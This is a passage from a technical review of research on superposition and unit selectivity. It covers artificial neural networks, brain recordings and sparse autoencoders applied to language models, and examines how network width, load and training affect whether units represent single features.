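Bowers and Martin both trained their networks to hold several words at once. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, tested networks without that training. Their networks were feedforward, meaning that signals pass once from input to output, and had 20 input, 20 hidden and 20 output units. Each network learned to produce a particular output pattern for each of several input patterns, which were presented one at a time. The researchers then presented two of the input patterns together. The correct response was to switch on every output unit that belonged to either of the two learned outputs.

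No network produced a complete combined pattern in any of the 75 trials, and average accuracy was 36%. A separate abstract by Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, reports an average of 38%, measured as the share of required output units that the network switched on. After examining smaller networks, with as few as two units per layer, Vanegdom and colleagues attributed the failure to backpropagation, the standard method of calculating weight changes. They argue that backpropagation gives every weight some role in every pattern, so each pattern is spread over the whole hidden layer.

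The earlier calculation for two features on one unit suggests a simpler reason. A unit can represent one pattern by high activity and another by low activity, and this causes no errors unless both patterns occur together. They never occurred together during training in these experiments, so training did not penalize this code. A shortage of hidden units was not the cause, since in one experiment the network had to copy ten patterns, each with a single active unit, and had 20 hidden units, enough to give each pattern its own.

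The word "cannot" in both titles is therefore too strong. The experiments show that training on single items does not prepare these networks for combinations, but they leave open whether training on some combinations would help with others. Training on some pairs and testing on the rest would answer that question.

In *Concept superposition and learning in standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, Garagnani (2025) argues that networks modelled more closely on the brain can combine items naturally. These networks use a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The version in Garagnani's simulations also weakens connections between cells whose activity does not coincide. Over time, each item acquires its own group of strongly connected cells, called a cell assembly.

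In one simulation, Garagnani used six areas, each with 625 excitatory cells, and sparse connections between neighbouring areas. After the network had learned 12 pairs of patterns, any two assemblies shared less than 5% of their cells over a wide range of criteria for membership. He then activated one assembly while another was already active, and the two remained distinct. When he removed the input, the newer assembly faded and only the older one stayed active. The simulation shows that two items can be active together without blending, but not that the network can keep both in memory.

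Garagnani attributes the small overlap to the learning rule and the sparse connections working together. His networks also differ from the feedforward ones in size and number of layers, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the small overlap. The 3,750 excitatory cells were also more than enough to form separate assemblies for 12 items. A test with many more items or far fewer cells would show whether the assemblies stay separate when capacity is limited.

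## Experiments that vary the number of hidden units

Most of the memory experiments kept the hidden layer at 200 units and varied how many words the network had to hold. Other experiments varied the number of hidden units while the network handled one input at a time, which separates the effect of width from the effect of load.

### Fewer units for single words

The list networks that developed selective units had also trained the longest, so Bowers and colleagues wanted to know whether a difficult task could produce such units even when the network didn't have to hold several words at once. They cut the hidden layer of the network that recalled single words from a vocabulary of 300, going from 200 units to 100, 50, 25 and 10. They stopped training once the network recalled every familiar word, which had taken 30,000 trials with 200 units.

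| Hidden units | Training trials | Recall of new words | Units with a selectivity score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 96.7% | 0 |
| 25 | 700,000 | 88.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 83.9% | 0 |

The task became far harder, but no unit at any width passed the threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.1, only one unit passed, in the layer of 100 units.

Layers of 25 and 10 units are too small to have a separate unit for each of the 30 speech sounds. They could still have had one for each of some sounds, such as the ten vowels, but they did not. Reducing the number of units therefore did not make these networks develop selective units. It is harder to tell whether it made selective units less likely, because the wider layers had none either.

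Ten units are enough for this task because only one sound can fill each place in a word. Suppose the directions for the ten vowels are evenly spaced around a circle. When one vowel is active, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the readings for its nearest neighbours are 0.81. A threshold between those values picks out the right vowel. Three such circles, one for each place in the word, need only six dimensions. Bowers and colleagues do not report which code their network used, but margins this small would help explain the ten million trials.

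### A peak at intermediate widths

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) tested many more widths in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, using artificial data. Each input was a list of 500 on-off values belonging to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions that were on in all its members. The other 450 positions were random, with a third of them on in the standard version. With only 12 positions and three classes, for example, every member of the first class would start with 1111 and continue with eight random values.

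The standard data set had 500 inputs, 50 from each class. The network had one hidden layer and had to produce a pattern of 50 output values for each class, half of them on. Gale and colleagues counted a hidden unit as selective if its responses to the 50 members of a class were all more than 0.05 above, or all more than 0.05 below, its responses to the other 450 inputs. That threshold is a tenth of the one used in the memory experiments, so the two sets of counts are not comparable.

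They calculate that a random ordering of the responses would separate a class this cleanly about four times in 10⁷¹. That figure ignores the shared block, which makes members of a class produce similar responses in a unit even before training. In Martin's memory networks, a similar overlap between words produced many selective units from random weights alone. Here the overlap should produce almost none, because with random weights the shared block typically shifts a class's average response by about half the spread within the class, and separating 50 inputs from 450 requires a shift of about five times the spread.

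All the networks reached 100% accuracy, and usually between 0 and 10% of their hidden units were selective. The number of selective units peaked at 1,000 hidden units, while the percentage peaked at 500. The peak in the number was shallow. In a later test, Gale and colleagues fitted curves that start at about 21 selective units (4%) for a layer of 500 and 20 (2%) for a layer of 1,000.

Gale and colleagues suggest that selective units are harder to train but use limited capacity more efficiently, and that a very wide layer has enough room to do without them. This is nearly the opposite of the toy-model account given by Elhage and colleagues and by Scherlis and colleagues, in which a shortage of dimensions makes rarely active features share them.

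The efficiency argument fits the results only for the wider layers. Both the number and the share of selective units fell as layers shrank below 500 units, whereas the share should be highest in the narrowest layers if a shortage of units favoured selectivity. Perhaps selective units were too hard to learn in such narrow layers, as Gale and colleagues' remark about effort might imply, but they did not test this.

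The fall at small widths does not confirm the toy-model account either, because the layers near the peak were not short of units. With ten classes, a layer of 500 units has 50 for each class. Doubling the number of inputs moved the peak to narrower layers, which suggests that the network was not memorising individual inputs. If it had been, there would have been 500 features instead of ten, and doubling the inputs should have moved the peak to wider layers.

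The decline in very wide layers may also have a less interesting explanation. When many units contribute to an output, each one can stay close to its random starting weights, so fewer units may cross a fixed threshold. Gale and colleagues found more selective units after longer training, and thought this was likely because some units cross the threshold late. However, they report that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached full accuracy, which counts against this explanation. Measuring how far each unit's weights moved at each width would help test it.

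### What the classes have in common

At a fixed width, changes to the data had large effects. Networks developed more selective units when there were fewer examples of each class and when fewer of the random positions were on. With only a ninth of those positions on, the number of selective units rose sharply and its peak moved to 2,000 hidden units. In this version of the data, any two inputs from the same class were closer to each other than any two inputs from different classes.

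Gale and colleagues then randomly switched off some positions in the shared blocks of each input. Selective units disappeared once about 40% of a block was off. The block was still nearly twice as dense as the random part of the input, so the class remained recognisable, but no position was on in every member of the class.

The form of the output also affected how many hidden units were selective. Gale and colleagues had avoided one-hot outputs, which give each class its own output unit, because they feared these would induce selective hidden units. When they tried one-hot outputs, the number of selective hidden units instead dropped drastically. They suggest that a network benefits from a few selective units but has less need to learn them if its output layer already contains some. Selective outputs do not always have this effect, since the list networks of Bowers and colleagues developed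 selective hidden units despite having one output unit for each sound.

### Unreliable units

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each of five levels of dropout:

| Share of hidden units switched off | Average number of selective units | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
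| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

Mild dropout slightly reduced the number of selective units, but severe dropout quadrupled it. Gale and colleagues argue that selective units protect against the noise dropout adds. With 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every step, while a code that relies on one unit is intact 80% of the time and loses everything otherwise. Duplicating that unit makes a complete loss less likely.

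Duplicates cannot be the whole explanation at 90% dropout. The average of 73.8 selective units is about seven per class, and if units drop out independently, all seven are off together in 48% of training steps, so the rest of the layer must also carry information about the class. The range also supports this, since at least one network trained at this level had no selective units.

Severe dropout raised the number of selective units, while a permanently narrow layer lowered it. Both leave fewer units available at each step, but a narrow layer always has the same units, so they can learn to work together. Dropout keeps changing which units are active together, which favours units that are useful on their own. This may be why the two had opposite effects.

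### Martin's comparison of widths

Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, varied width in networks that classified irises, handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. He trained 108 networks with a total of 20, 40, 200 or 400 hidden units and excluded those that failed to learn. His four measures of selectivity, described earlier for cats and dogs, gave different answers about width:

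| Hidden units | Networks kept (iris networks) | Minimum gap | Mean activity | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 (9) | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 17 (9) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 24 (9) | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 23 (9) | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Narrower networks were more selective by the minimum gap and by maximum informedness. The other two measures showed no statistically significant effect of width.

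The mix of tasks makes these averages misleading. Irises were the easiest to classify, and all the iris networks learned, while many of the narrow image networks failed. Iris networks therefore make up 64% of the smallest group but 39% of the largest. They also scored higher than the other networks, averaging 0.27 against 0.01 for the minimum gap and 0.96 against 0.65 for maximum informedness.

If width had no effect and every network had the average score for its type, the changing mix of types alone would lower the minimum gap from 0.18 at 20 units to 0.11 at 400. That is more than the observed fall, which may therefore have nothing to do with width. The changing mix would also lower maximum informedness from 0.85 to 0.77, but this is less than half of the observed fall. Narrower layers were therefore probably somewhat more selective by this measure, although a comparison within each task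 would be better evidence.

Such an effect would agree with the wide end of Gale and colleagues' curve but not with its narrow end. Martin's measure also increases with a moderate preference for a class, whereas Gale and colleagues counted only complete separation. His tasks had three or ten classes, so even a single layer of 20 units was large enough for every class to have its own unit. Only some of his four-layer networks, which divided the units equally between layers, had layers with fewer units than classes.

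Martin also compared systematic classes, whose members resemble one another, with more arbitrary ones. Some of these experiments used artificial data and layers of 10 to 500 units, while others used handwritten digits and layers of 10, 100 or 500 units. Making classes more systematic raised selectivity, which agrees with Gale and colleagues' results with damaged blocks. If all the members of a class have something in common, one unit can detect it and so separate the class from the others. The members of an arbitrary class have no such common feature, so the network has to combine several units to recognise them.

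### Sharing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues explain how features come to share units even in a layer with room for all of them, an effect they call incidental polysemanticity.

Their network is an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, with tied weights and a ReLU on each output, but it has at least as many hidden units as features. Each input contains exactly one active feature. Training also applies a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which for these inputs is the same as penalising hidden activity.

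At the start, every feature has a small random weight to every hidden unit. The reconstruction error makes a weight grow at a rate proportional to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. Suppose the growth rate is a tenth of the weight and the penalty is 0.02. A weight of 0.3 then grows at 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 shrinks at 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. The gap widens until each feature has only one large weight left, usually to the unit to which its weight was largest at the start.

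Two features may have their largest weights on the same unit. If those weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and training removes the weaker feature from the unit. If the signs are opposite, both features stay on the unit and form the same opposed pair as in the simplest toy model, even though the network has plenty of hidden units to represent them separately.

The expected number of such pairs is easy to calculate. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and the two features in a pair have the same favourite among m units with probability 1/m. About half of these collisions involve opposite signs, so the expected number of shared units is close to d²/4m. For 256 features, which form 32,640 pairs, this gives:

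| Hidden units | Expected collisions | Expected shared units |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units, and the number of shared units closely followed this formula. The arithmetic is the same as for shared birthdays, which are common even in groups of far fewer than 365 people. The expected number of shared units falls to one at 64 units per feature.

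If scarcity causes sharing, wider layers should have fewer shared units, but incidental sharing also falls as the layer gets wider. A downward trend by itself is therefore weak evidence for scarcity. Retraining the network from different random weights would help distinguish the two causes. Incidental sharing should pair different features each time, whereas sharing that saves room should depend on how important the features are and how often they are active. An experimenter could also start training with one feature on each unit. If the sharing is incidental, that arrangement should survive, because its loss is no higher than it would be with shared units.

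This result depends on the penalty. Without it, the hidden layer has no privileged basis, so counting shared units means little. Lecomte and colleagues identify noise in the units' activity as another possible cause of sharing. But noise need not always favour sharing, since severe dropout increased the number of selective units in Gale and colleagues' networks.

The low load also matters. Training never presented two features together, as in the feedforward networks of Vanegdom and colleagues, so it put no pressure on the network to separate an opposed pair. If features sometimes occurred together in the training data, sharing would cause errors, and many pairs would probably stop sharing a unit. Varying how often features occur together, at a fixed width, would test whether a higher load can undo accidental sharing.

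### Shared units that more width does not multiply

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes another toy model, in which a fixed random projection mixes the features into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. After training, some hidden units responded to single features. Others were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to many features, and these served a separate function.

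The polysemantic units made nearly the same small correction to every output. Active features in this model can take any value between 0 and 1, so a weak signal may come from a weakly active feature or from interference by other features. The best estimate is then slightly above zero, and the polysemantic units produced this estimate by passing a weak copy of the whole embedding to the outputs.

The number of polysemantic units stayed very close to the number of dimensions in the embedding. Copying a list of numbers linearly takes no more units than the list has entries, so more polysemantic units would not have helped, even in a wider hidden layer. Their number thus depended on the size of the layer's input. An experiment that reported only the share of polysemantic units would show a decline as the layer grew, even if their number stayed the same.

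### Activation functions and starting weights

Networks of the same width can also develop different patterns of selectivity while learning the same task. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* (Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham, 2023) studies a small model of how a brain circuit might learn to sort stimuli into two categories. The model's units have an S-shaped activation function with an adjustable threshold and steepness. In the main example, there are 20 unrelated stimuli, half in category A and half in category B.

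They used an index common in neuroscience, (D − S)/(D + S), where D is the average squared difference between a unit's responses to two stimuli from different categories, and S is the same average for two stimuli from the same category. The index was close to zero on average before training and rose in every circuit that learned the task, whatever the settings.

The index measures how consistently a unit distinguishes the categories, not how strongly. A unit that always responds at 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B gets the maximum score of 1, although it is highly active for both and its minimum gap is only 0.1. This helps reconcile the result with Martin's finding that arbitrary classes lower selectivity, because with unrelated stimuli, units can still distinguish the categories reliably while responding to both.

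The pattern across the whole layer was less predictable. In some circuits, units that became more active for A became less active for B, and about as many units preferred A as preferred B. In others, a unit's responses to both categories rose or fell together, and far more units preferred one category than the other. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the activation function, the starting weights, the learning rates and the number of stimuli. Someone looking for units that prefer B could therefore find many in one circuit and few in another, even though both had learned to tell A from B.

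Experiments on width need to control for these settings, which is difficult because changing the width can also change the starting weights. Martin's networks used He initialisation, a standard scheme that gives the connections leaving a wide layer smaller random starting weights than those leaving a narrow one. Layers of 20 and 400 units therefore differ in their starting weights as well as their width. Training each width with several scales of starting weights would show how much of the difference in selectivity comes from width and how much from the starting weights.

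## Evidence from parallel tasks, working memory and brain recordings

People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't do two sums in their heads at once. In an experiment by Shaffer (1975), participants learned to repeat spoken words aloud while typing a different text from sight. Typing the words they heard while reading the text aloud was almost impossible, even after long practice, although both conditions involve listening, looking, speaking and typing. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues attribute the difference to shared representations. Repeating speech can rely on the sounds of words, and copying text can rely on their spelling, but typing spoken words and reading aloud each need both.

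Here the load is the number of tasks a network performs at once, each with its own stimulus.

### Sharing speeds learning and hinders multitasking

Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, trained networks with 100 hidden units on nine tasks. The input layer had 45 units for the stimulus and nine to indicate the task. The 15 output units formed three groups of five. Each task used five of the stimulus values to choose one unit in one output group. They varied how many of those five values tasks with different output groups shared, from none to all five, and trained 100 networks at each of the six levels of overlap.

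During training, the researchers presented one task at a time. They then switched on two task units together and measured the share of activity in each relevant output group that came from the correct unit. If all five units in a group were equally active, that share would be 20%.

The networks developed more similar connections to the hidden layer for tasks that had more inputs in common, and they were worse at performing those tasks together. In a later version of the experiment in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, the two-task score fell from about 61% with no common inputs to about 50% with complete overlap. The networks also learned faster as overlap rose, with the largest gain at the highest levels of overlap.

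Changing the inputs also changes the tasks, so Musslick and colleagues also varied sharing while keeping the tasks the same, by setting how similar the connections from the task units to the hidden layer were at the start of training. When tasks had all their inputs in common, networks that started with more similar connections learned faster but were less accurate on two tasks at once. When tasks had fewer inputs in common, similar connections sped up learning less but still harmed multitasking. The number of hidden units stayed at 100, so this is good evidence that sharing itself causes the interference.

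In a simplified linear network, the trade-off has a formula:

t² ∝ Q/M

Here t is the number of training steps, Q is the largest number of tasks the network can perform together, and M is the number of input groups and also of output groups. If all tasks with the same input use the same hidden units, training on one task also trains connections that the others need. To perform Q tasks together, the network must divide its output groups into Q sets, each with its own hidden units, so fewer tasks train each connection. A network that can perform four tasks together takes twice as long to train as a network that can perform only one at a time.

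### How many tasks can run together

Even tasks with different inputs and different outputs can conflict. Suppose a person sees the word RED in green ink and has to name the ink colour while pressing a button assigned to the word. The button task activates the same representation of the word that reading aloud uses, which pushes the speech output toward "red". A separate representation of words for the button task would avoid the conflict.

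In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) predicted how many tasks a network can perform at once. They drew each task as a line from an input to an output. Two tasks conflict if their lines meet at either end, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. The largest set of tasks without a conflict is the most the network should be able to perform at once. For example, a network with five inputs and five outputs can perform only one task at a time if it has learned all 25 possible tasks. If it has learned only five, each with its own input and output, it can perform all five at once.

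Petri and colleagues trained 480 networks on between four and 30 tasks and inferred which tasks conflicted from activity recorded while each task ran alone. They used these conflicts to predict how many tasks each network could perform together, and the predictions agreed almost perfectly with the largest number the networks could perform at 90% accuracy. However, they fixed some of the weights so that tasks with the same inputs would use the same hidden representation. The experiment therefore shows the effects of sharing, but not whether training would have produced it.

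The maximum also assumes that the tasks can be chosen freely. Petri and colleagues calculate that it grows in proportion to the size of the network, but that the number of tasks a network can expect to combine grows much more slowly when the tasks depend on circumstances. The limit was even stricter in simulations by Feng and colleagues (2014), which *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* reproduces. When each task's pathway overlapped with 20% of the others, the best number to run at once stayed below 14 in one of their two models, even with 1,000 pathways.

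That limit depends on how overlap grows with the network. If 100 pathways form five groups of 20, and every pathway conflicts with the rest of its group, five can run together, one from each group. With 1,000 pathways in five groups of 200, the overlap is still 20% and the limit is still five. But if the groups stay at 20 pathways, 1,000 pathways form 50 groups, and 50 can run together. These calculations measure a network's size by its number of representations or pathways, not its number of units, m, so they do not rule out that a wider hidden layer would help with a fixed set of tasks.

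### Training on several tasks at once

In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when training includes simultaneous tasks. They trained a convolutional network on examples from a simulated drone above an ocean. The network received a GPS position and a camera image. In each of four tasks, it had to use one of these inputs to report either a location in the image or a type of object, such as a whale or a boat. It could perform at most two tasks at once.

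They first set the share of hidden units that the tasks had in common to values from 0% to 100%. As in the smaller networks, those that shared more units learned faster but made more errors when performing tasks simultaneously. Even networks with no shared hidden units made some errors, so this kind of overlap was not the only source of interference.

In the next experiment, every network started with heavily shared representations that could change during training. The researchers varied the proportion of training that involved two tasks at once, from none to 90%. With more multitasking, the networks learned more slowly, and their average hidden patterns for different tasks became less correlated, especially in later layers. The networks saw the same examples in the same order, so the load during training caused the tasks' representations to separate. Bowers and colleagues predicted a change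 in the same direction for words in short-term memory.

The separation can occur without selective units. For example, the patterns 1100 and 1010 are uncorrelated, even though the first unit is active in both. Ravi and colleagues measured correlations between whole patterns, so their result is compatible with Martin's finding that networks can hold several words without highly selective units.

Whether separation is worthwhile depends on the penalty for doing tasks one after another. Ravi and colleagues built a learning program that chose between single-task and multitask training, and it chose single-task training less often as that penalty rose. They also point out that several copies of a network could each perform a different task, although this would require more memory and computation. Extra units can therefore replace separation within a single network.

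### Working memory with shared random connections

Working memory, which keeps information available for use over short periods, holds only a few items. *A Flexible Model of Working Memory* (Bouchacourt and Buschman, 2019) attributes this limit to interference between items that share units. The model has a sensory layer and a smaller second layer. The sensory layer has a separate group of units for each location, and each unit responds most strongly to a particular value, such as a colour. These units connect at random to the second layer, which sends activity back to them. An item stays in memory because its activity circulates between the two layers after the stimulus has gone.

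Because the connections are random, the model can hold any combination of values without having learned it. But each unit in the second layer receives signals from many sensory units, so the items interfere with one another there. As the number of items rises, the feedback to each one becomes less accurate. Some memories become less precise and others disappear, even though the model has no fixed number of slots.

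Single units also become less informative about each item as more items are added. A unit in the random layer may respond strongly to one colour when it is the only item, but with several items the unit's activity depends on all of them. If four independent items contribute equally to the variation in a unit's activity, each explains a quarter of it.

*Neural Substrates of Cognitive Capacity Limitations* (2011) reports a similar loss in monkeys. Buschman and colleagues recorded from frontal and parietal cortex while the monkeys remembered displays of two to five coloured squares. Cells carried less information about a square when more squares appeared in the same half of the visual field. Adding squares to the other half made no difference, which suggests that the loss depends on which items share a population of cells, not just on the total number.

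This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that load favours selectivity. Bowers and colleagues studied which units develop over millions of training trials with several words, and they tested those units on one word at a time. The monkey recordings show how the tuning of existing cells changes with the number of items in each trial. Often having to hold several items could lead a network to develop more selective units, and those units could still become less selective whenever the network holds several items at once. Bouchacourt and Buschman's model can't show how load affects learning, because its sharing comes from fixed random connections.

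### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Warden and Miller found that when monkeys had to remember a second object, the activity in prefrontal cortex that represented the first object changed. That activity would have stayed largely unchanged if each object had its own group of cells. *Effective Visual Working Memory Capacity* describes their conclusion that a single population holds several objects, and that the strength of its responses also reflects the order in which they appeared.

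Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from this experiment in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and then either judged whether a test sequence matched or picked out the objects in the right order. Many cells had mixed selectivity: their responses depended on combinations of the task and the objects. A cell might respond to a particular object only when it came second and only in one of the two tasks.

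Such cells can make later decisions easier. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and an animal must respond when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b, followed by a threshold, gives the right answer in all four cases. With a third cell that is active only when both are 1, the weighted sum a + b − 2ab gives the right answer in all four. A later area could therefore learn many different rules from the same population by changing only its readout weights. The cells must combine the features nonlinearly. The two units in the earlier 45-degree rotation also respond to mixtures, but any weighted sum of their responses is also a weighted sum of the original features.

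Rigotti and colleagues measured this benefit by estimating how many independent dimensions the population's responses occupied across conditions. The number was high when the monkeys performed correctly and dropped when they made errors, although the cells still carried information about the objects. This links mixed selectivity to good performance, but something else, such as lapses of attention, could have affected both.

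Nonlinear mixed selectivity is the reverse of superposition because it spreads a few variables over more dimensions than they need. The experiment varied only the task and the two objects, while the researchers recorded from hundreds of cells. The prefrontal cortex also represents many other things, so it may still have too few neurons for all of them, but mixed selectivity is not evidence of that.

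### Highly selective cells in the human brain

The best-known selective cells were found in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. One cell responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to hardly any of the other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

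These cells may look like localist units only because patients can view just a small sample of what they know. In *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe*, Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated from similar recordings that a cell responds to roughly half a percent of items. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

A test with 100 pictures would easily miss this. If each picture independently has a 0.5% chance of activating a given cell, the cell has a 39% chance of responding to at least one picture and a 30% chance of responding to exactly one. So about three-quarters of the cells that respond at all will respond to only one picture and look perfectly selective.

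The real number of items per cell could be lower than 50. Electrodes can easily miss cells that almost never fire, and researchers often chose pictures of people and places the patients knew well, which may be more likely to produce a response. The estimate also doesn't show whether the items a cell responds to are related. A cell would be polysemantic if it responded to 100 unrelated things, but not if it responded to 100 actors.

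Bowers (2009) argued in a review that highly selective cells support theories in which single units represent whole objects or words. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, replied that his view of distributed codes was too narrow. In such a code, each item can be a pattern over many units even if each unit responds to only a small share of all items. The estimate of 50 to 150 is compatible with this.

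They also objected that it is hard to say what a localist unit means. The Jennifer Aniston cell, for instance, might represent her face, everything the patient knows about her, or the television series that made her famous. This is a fair objection to the claim that one cell represents one person, but it doesn't explain why the brain has such selective cells.

### Separate codes and fast learning

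Bowers and colleagues trace one explanation, based on long-term memory, to Marr (1971), who suggested that the hippocampus uses very sparse codes so that it can learn quickly without damaging older memories. Networks with heavily shared units often fail at this. When they learn something new in a few large steps, they can abruptly forget what they knew, a problem called catastrophic interference.

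A small invented network with four input units shows how this happens. Its single output is the weighted sum of the inputs. It should output 1 for memory A, the pattern 1100, and −1 for memory B, the pattern 0110. The network learns each memory in a single step, by changing the weights of the active units equally so that the output is correct.

| Stage | Weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
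| After learning A | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After then learning B | 0.5, −0.25, −0.75, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| After alternating A and B many times | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | −1 |

Learning B destroys three-quarters of the correct output for A, because both memories use the second unit. If B were 0011, it would use none of A's units, and A would be unaffected. But the last row shows that the four units can store both memories even when they overlap, so the damage comes from learning one after the other, not from a lack of capacity.

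McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) built their theory of complementary learning systems around this difference. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in separate codes and then reactivates them, so that the cortex can learn slowly from a mixture of old and new, using overlapping codes that help it generalise to new cases. Bowers and colleagues accept the argument for the hippocampus but question the strict division between it and the cortex, because their recurrent network recalled new words when it had developed selective units.

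Fast learning requires only that memories overlap little. Sparse distributed patterns can achieve this without a dedicated unit for each memory. Fast learning also needs no load in the sense of k, since the example never presents A and B together.

### Recordings and the question of cause

A selective cell in the hippocampus therefore has at least two possible explanations, the need to learn quickly and the need to keep several things in mind. Researchers can't distinguish between them by recording the cell's responses. Such recordings also don't show how many features, d, a brain area represents, and the recorded cells are a tiny part of its width, m. Researchers can change how many squares a monkey has to remember, but this shows how load affects current activity, not how the code developed.

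Anatomy provides only rough evidence about sharing. Each area of the macaque cortex connects to about 20 to 40 others. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* notes that networks with this many connections per representation can run few tasks in parallel, but acknowledges that one brain area may contain several separate populations.

Training studies come closer to identifying a cause. Garner and Dux (2015) had one group of people practise two tasks, separately and together, while a control group practised visual search. Brain scans showed that the patterns of activity for the two tasks became more distinct in the first group than in the control group. The simulations of multitask training would predict this, but practising each task on its own might have been enough to separate the patterns. A control group that practised the same two tasks only one at a time would help rule this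 out. Even then, the scans could not show whether single cells had become more selective, because each measurement combines the activity of very many cells.

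## Observations of large trained networks

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial networks can record every unit and retrain the same design with a wider layer. To show that limited capacity causes sharing in a realistic network, they would need to find that a decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions, and that widening the layer, with the same data and training, reduces the sharing.

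Polysemantic units, which respond to several features, are not evidence that limited capacity causes sharing, since rotations and random starting weights can also produce them. It is also hard to tell what a unit in a large network responds to. Researchers usually look for a pattern in the inputs that activate it most strongly, but Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained units.

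Prieto and colleagues trained a network with 800 units on Wikipedia passages, and decoders recovered about 4,600 words from it, so it meets the first condition. The researchers knew what the features were because they had chosen them, but nobody has a list of the features in a large language model.

### Early evidence from single units

Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Shi and colleagues describe, tested the Pythia family of language models for more than a hundred yes-or-no properties of text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activity, and limited how many units each probe could use. If a probe using one unit does as well as a probe using many, the layer has a unit that is nearly selective for that property.

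Researchers found single units in middle layers that detected French text or program code. Removing one French unit raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model depended much less on its French unit, perhaps because other units served the same function. The two models differ in depth as well as width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding units.

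Early layers used a different kind of code. Some units distinguished a compound word from other pairs that shared one of its tokens. For example, such a unit might respond to "blood pressure" but not to "blood test" or "air pressure". The same units also responded to unrelated phrases, so each was ambiguous on its own. For one compound, however, adding the activities of three such units separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations that the researchers observed.

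Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, though they did not try to show that there were more features than units. Shi and colleagues point out that the compound might instead be a combination of finer features, each with its own unit. For example, one unit might detect medical language and another the end of a fixed phrase, and the compound would be the only phrase with all the properties the units detect. The units would then look polysemantic only because the experimenters had chosen the wrong features.

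### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a layer's activities to find the layer's features. The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues compresses many features into a few units, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse this. It converts the m activities into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. Each latent has a direction, and the sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activities by adding the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active latents small. If the layer's activities are a sparse sum of feature directions, each latent should come to match one feature.

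*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) credits Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) with the first demonstrations. These used small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. By mid-2024, researchers could apply the method to models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a report of as many as 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024.

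Layers in language models typically have a few thousand dimensions, so 34 million features would easily satisfy the first condition. But the experimenter chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder has. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents per dimension, which gave 73,728 for a layer of 2,304 units in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They also set the average number of latents active on each token to values from 80 to 320. The method therefore measures neither the number of features, d, nor the load, k.

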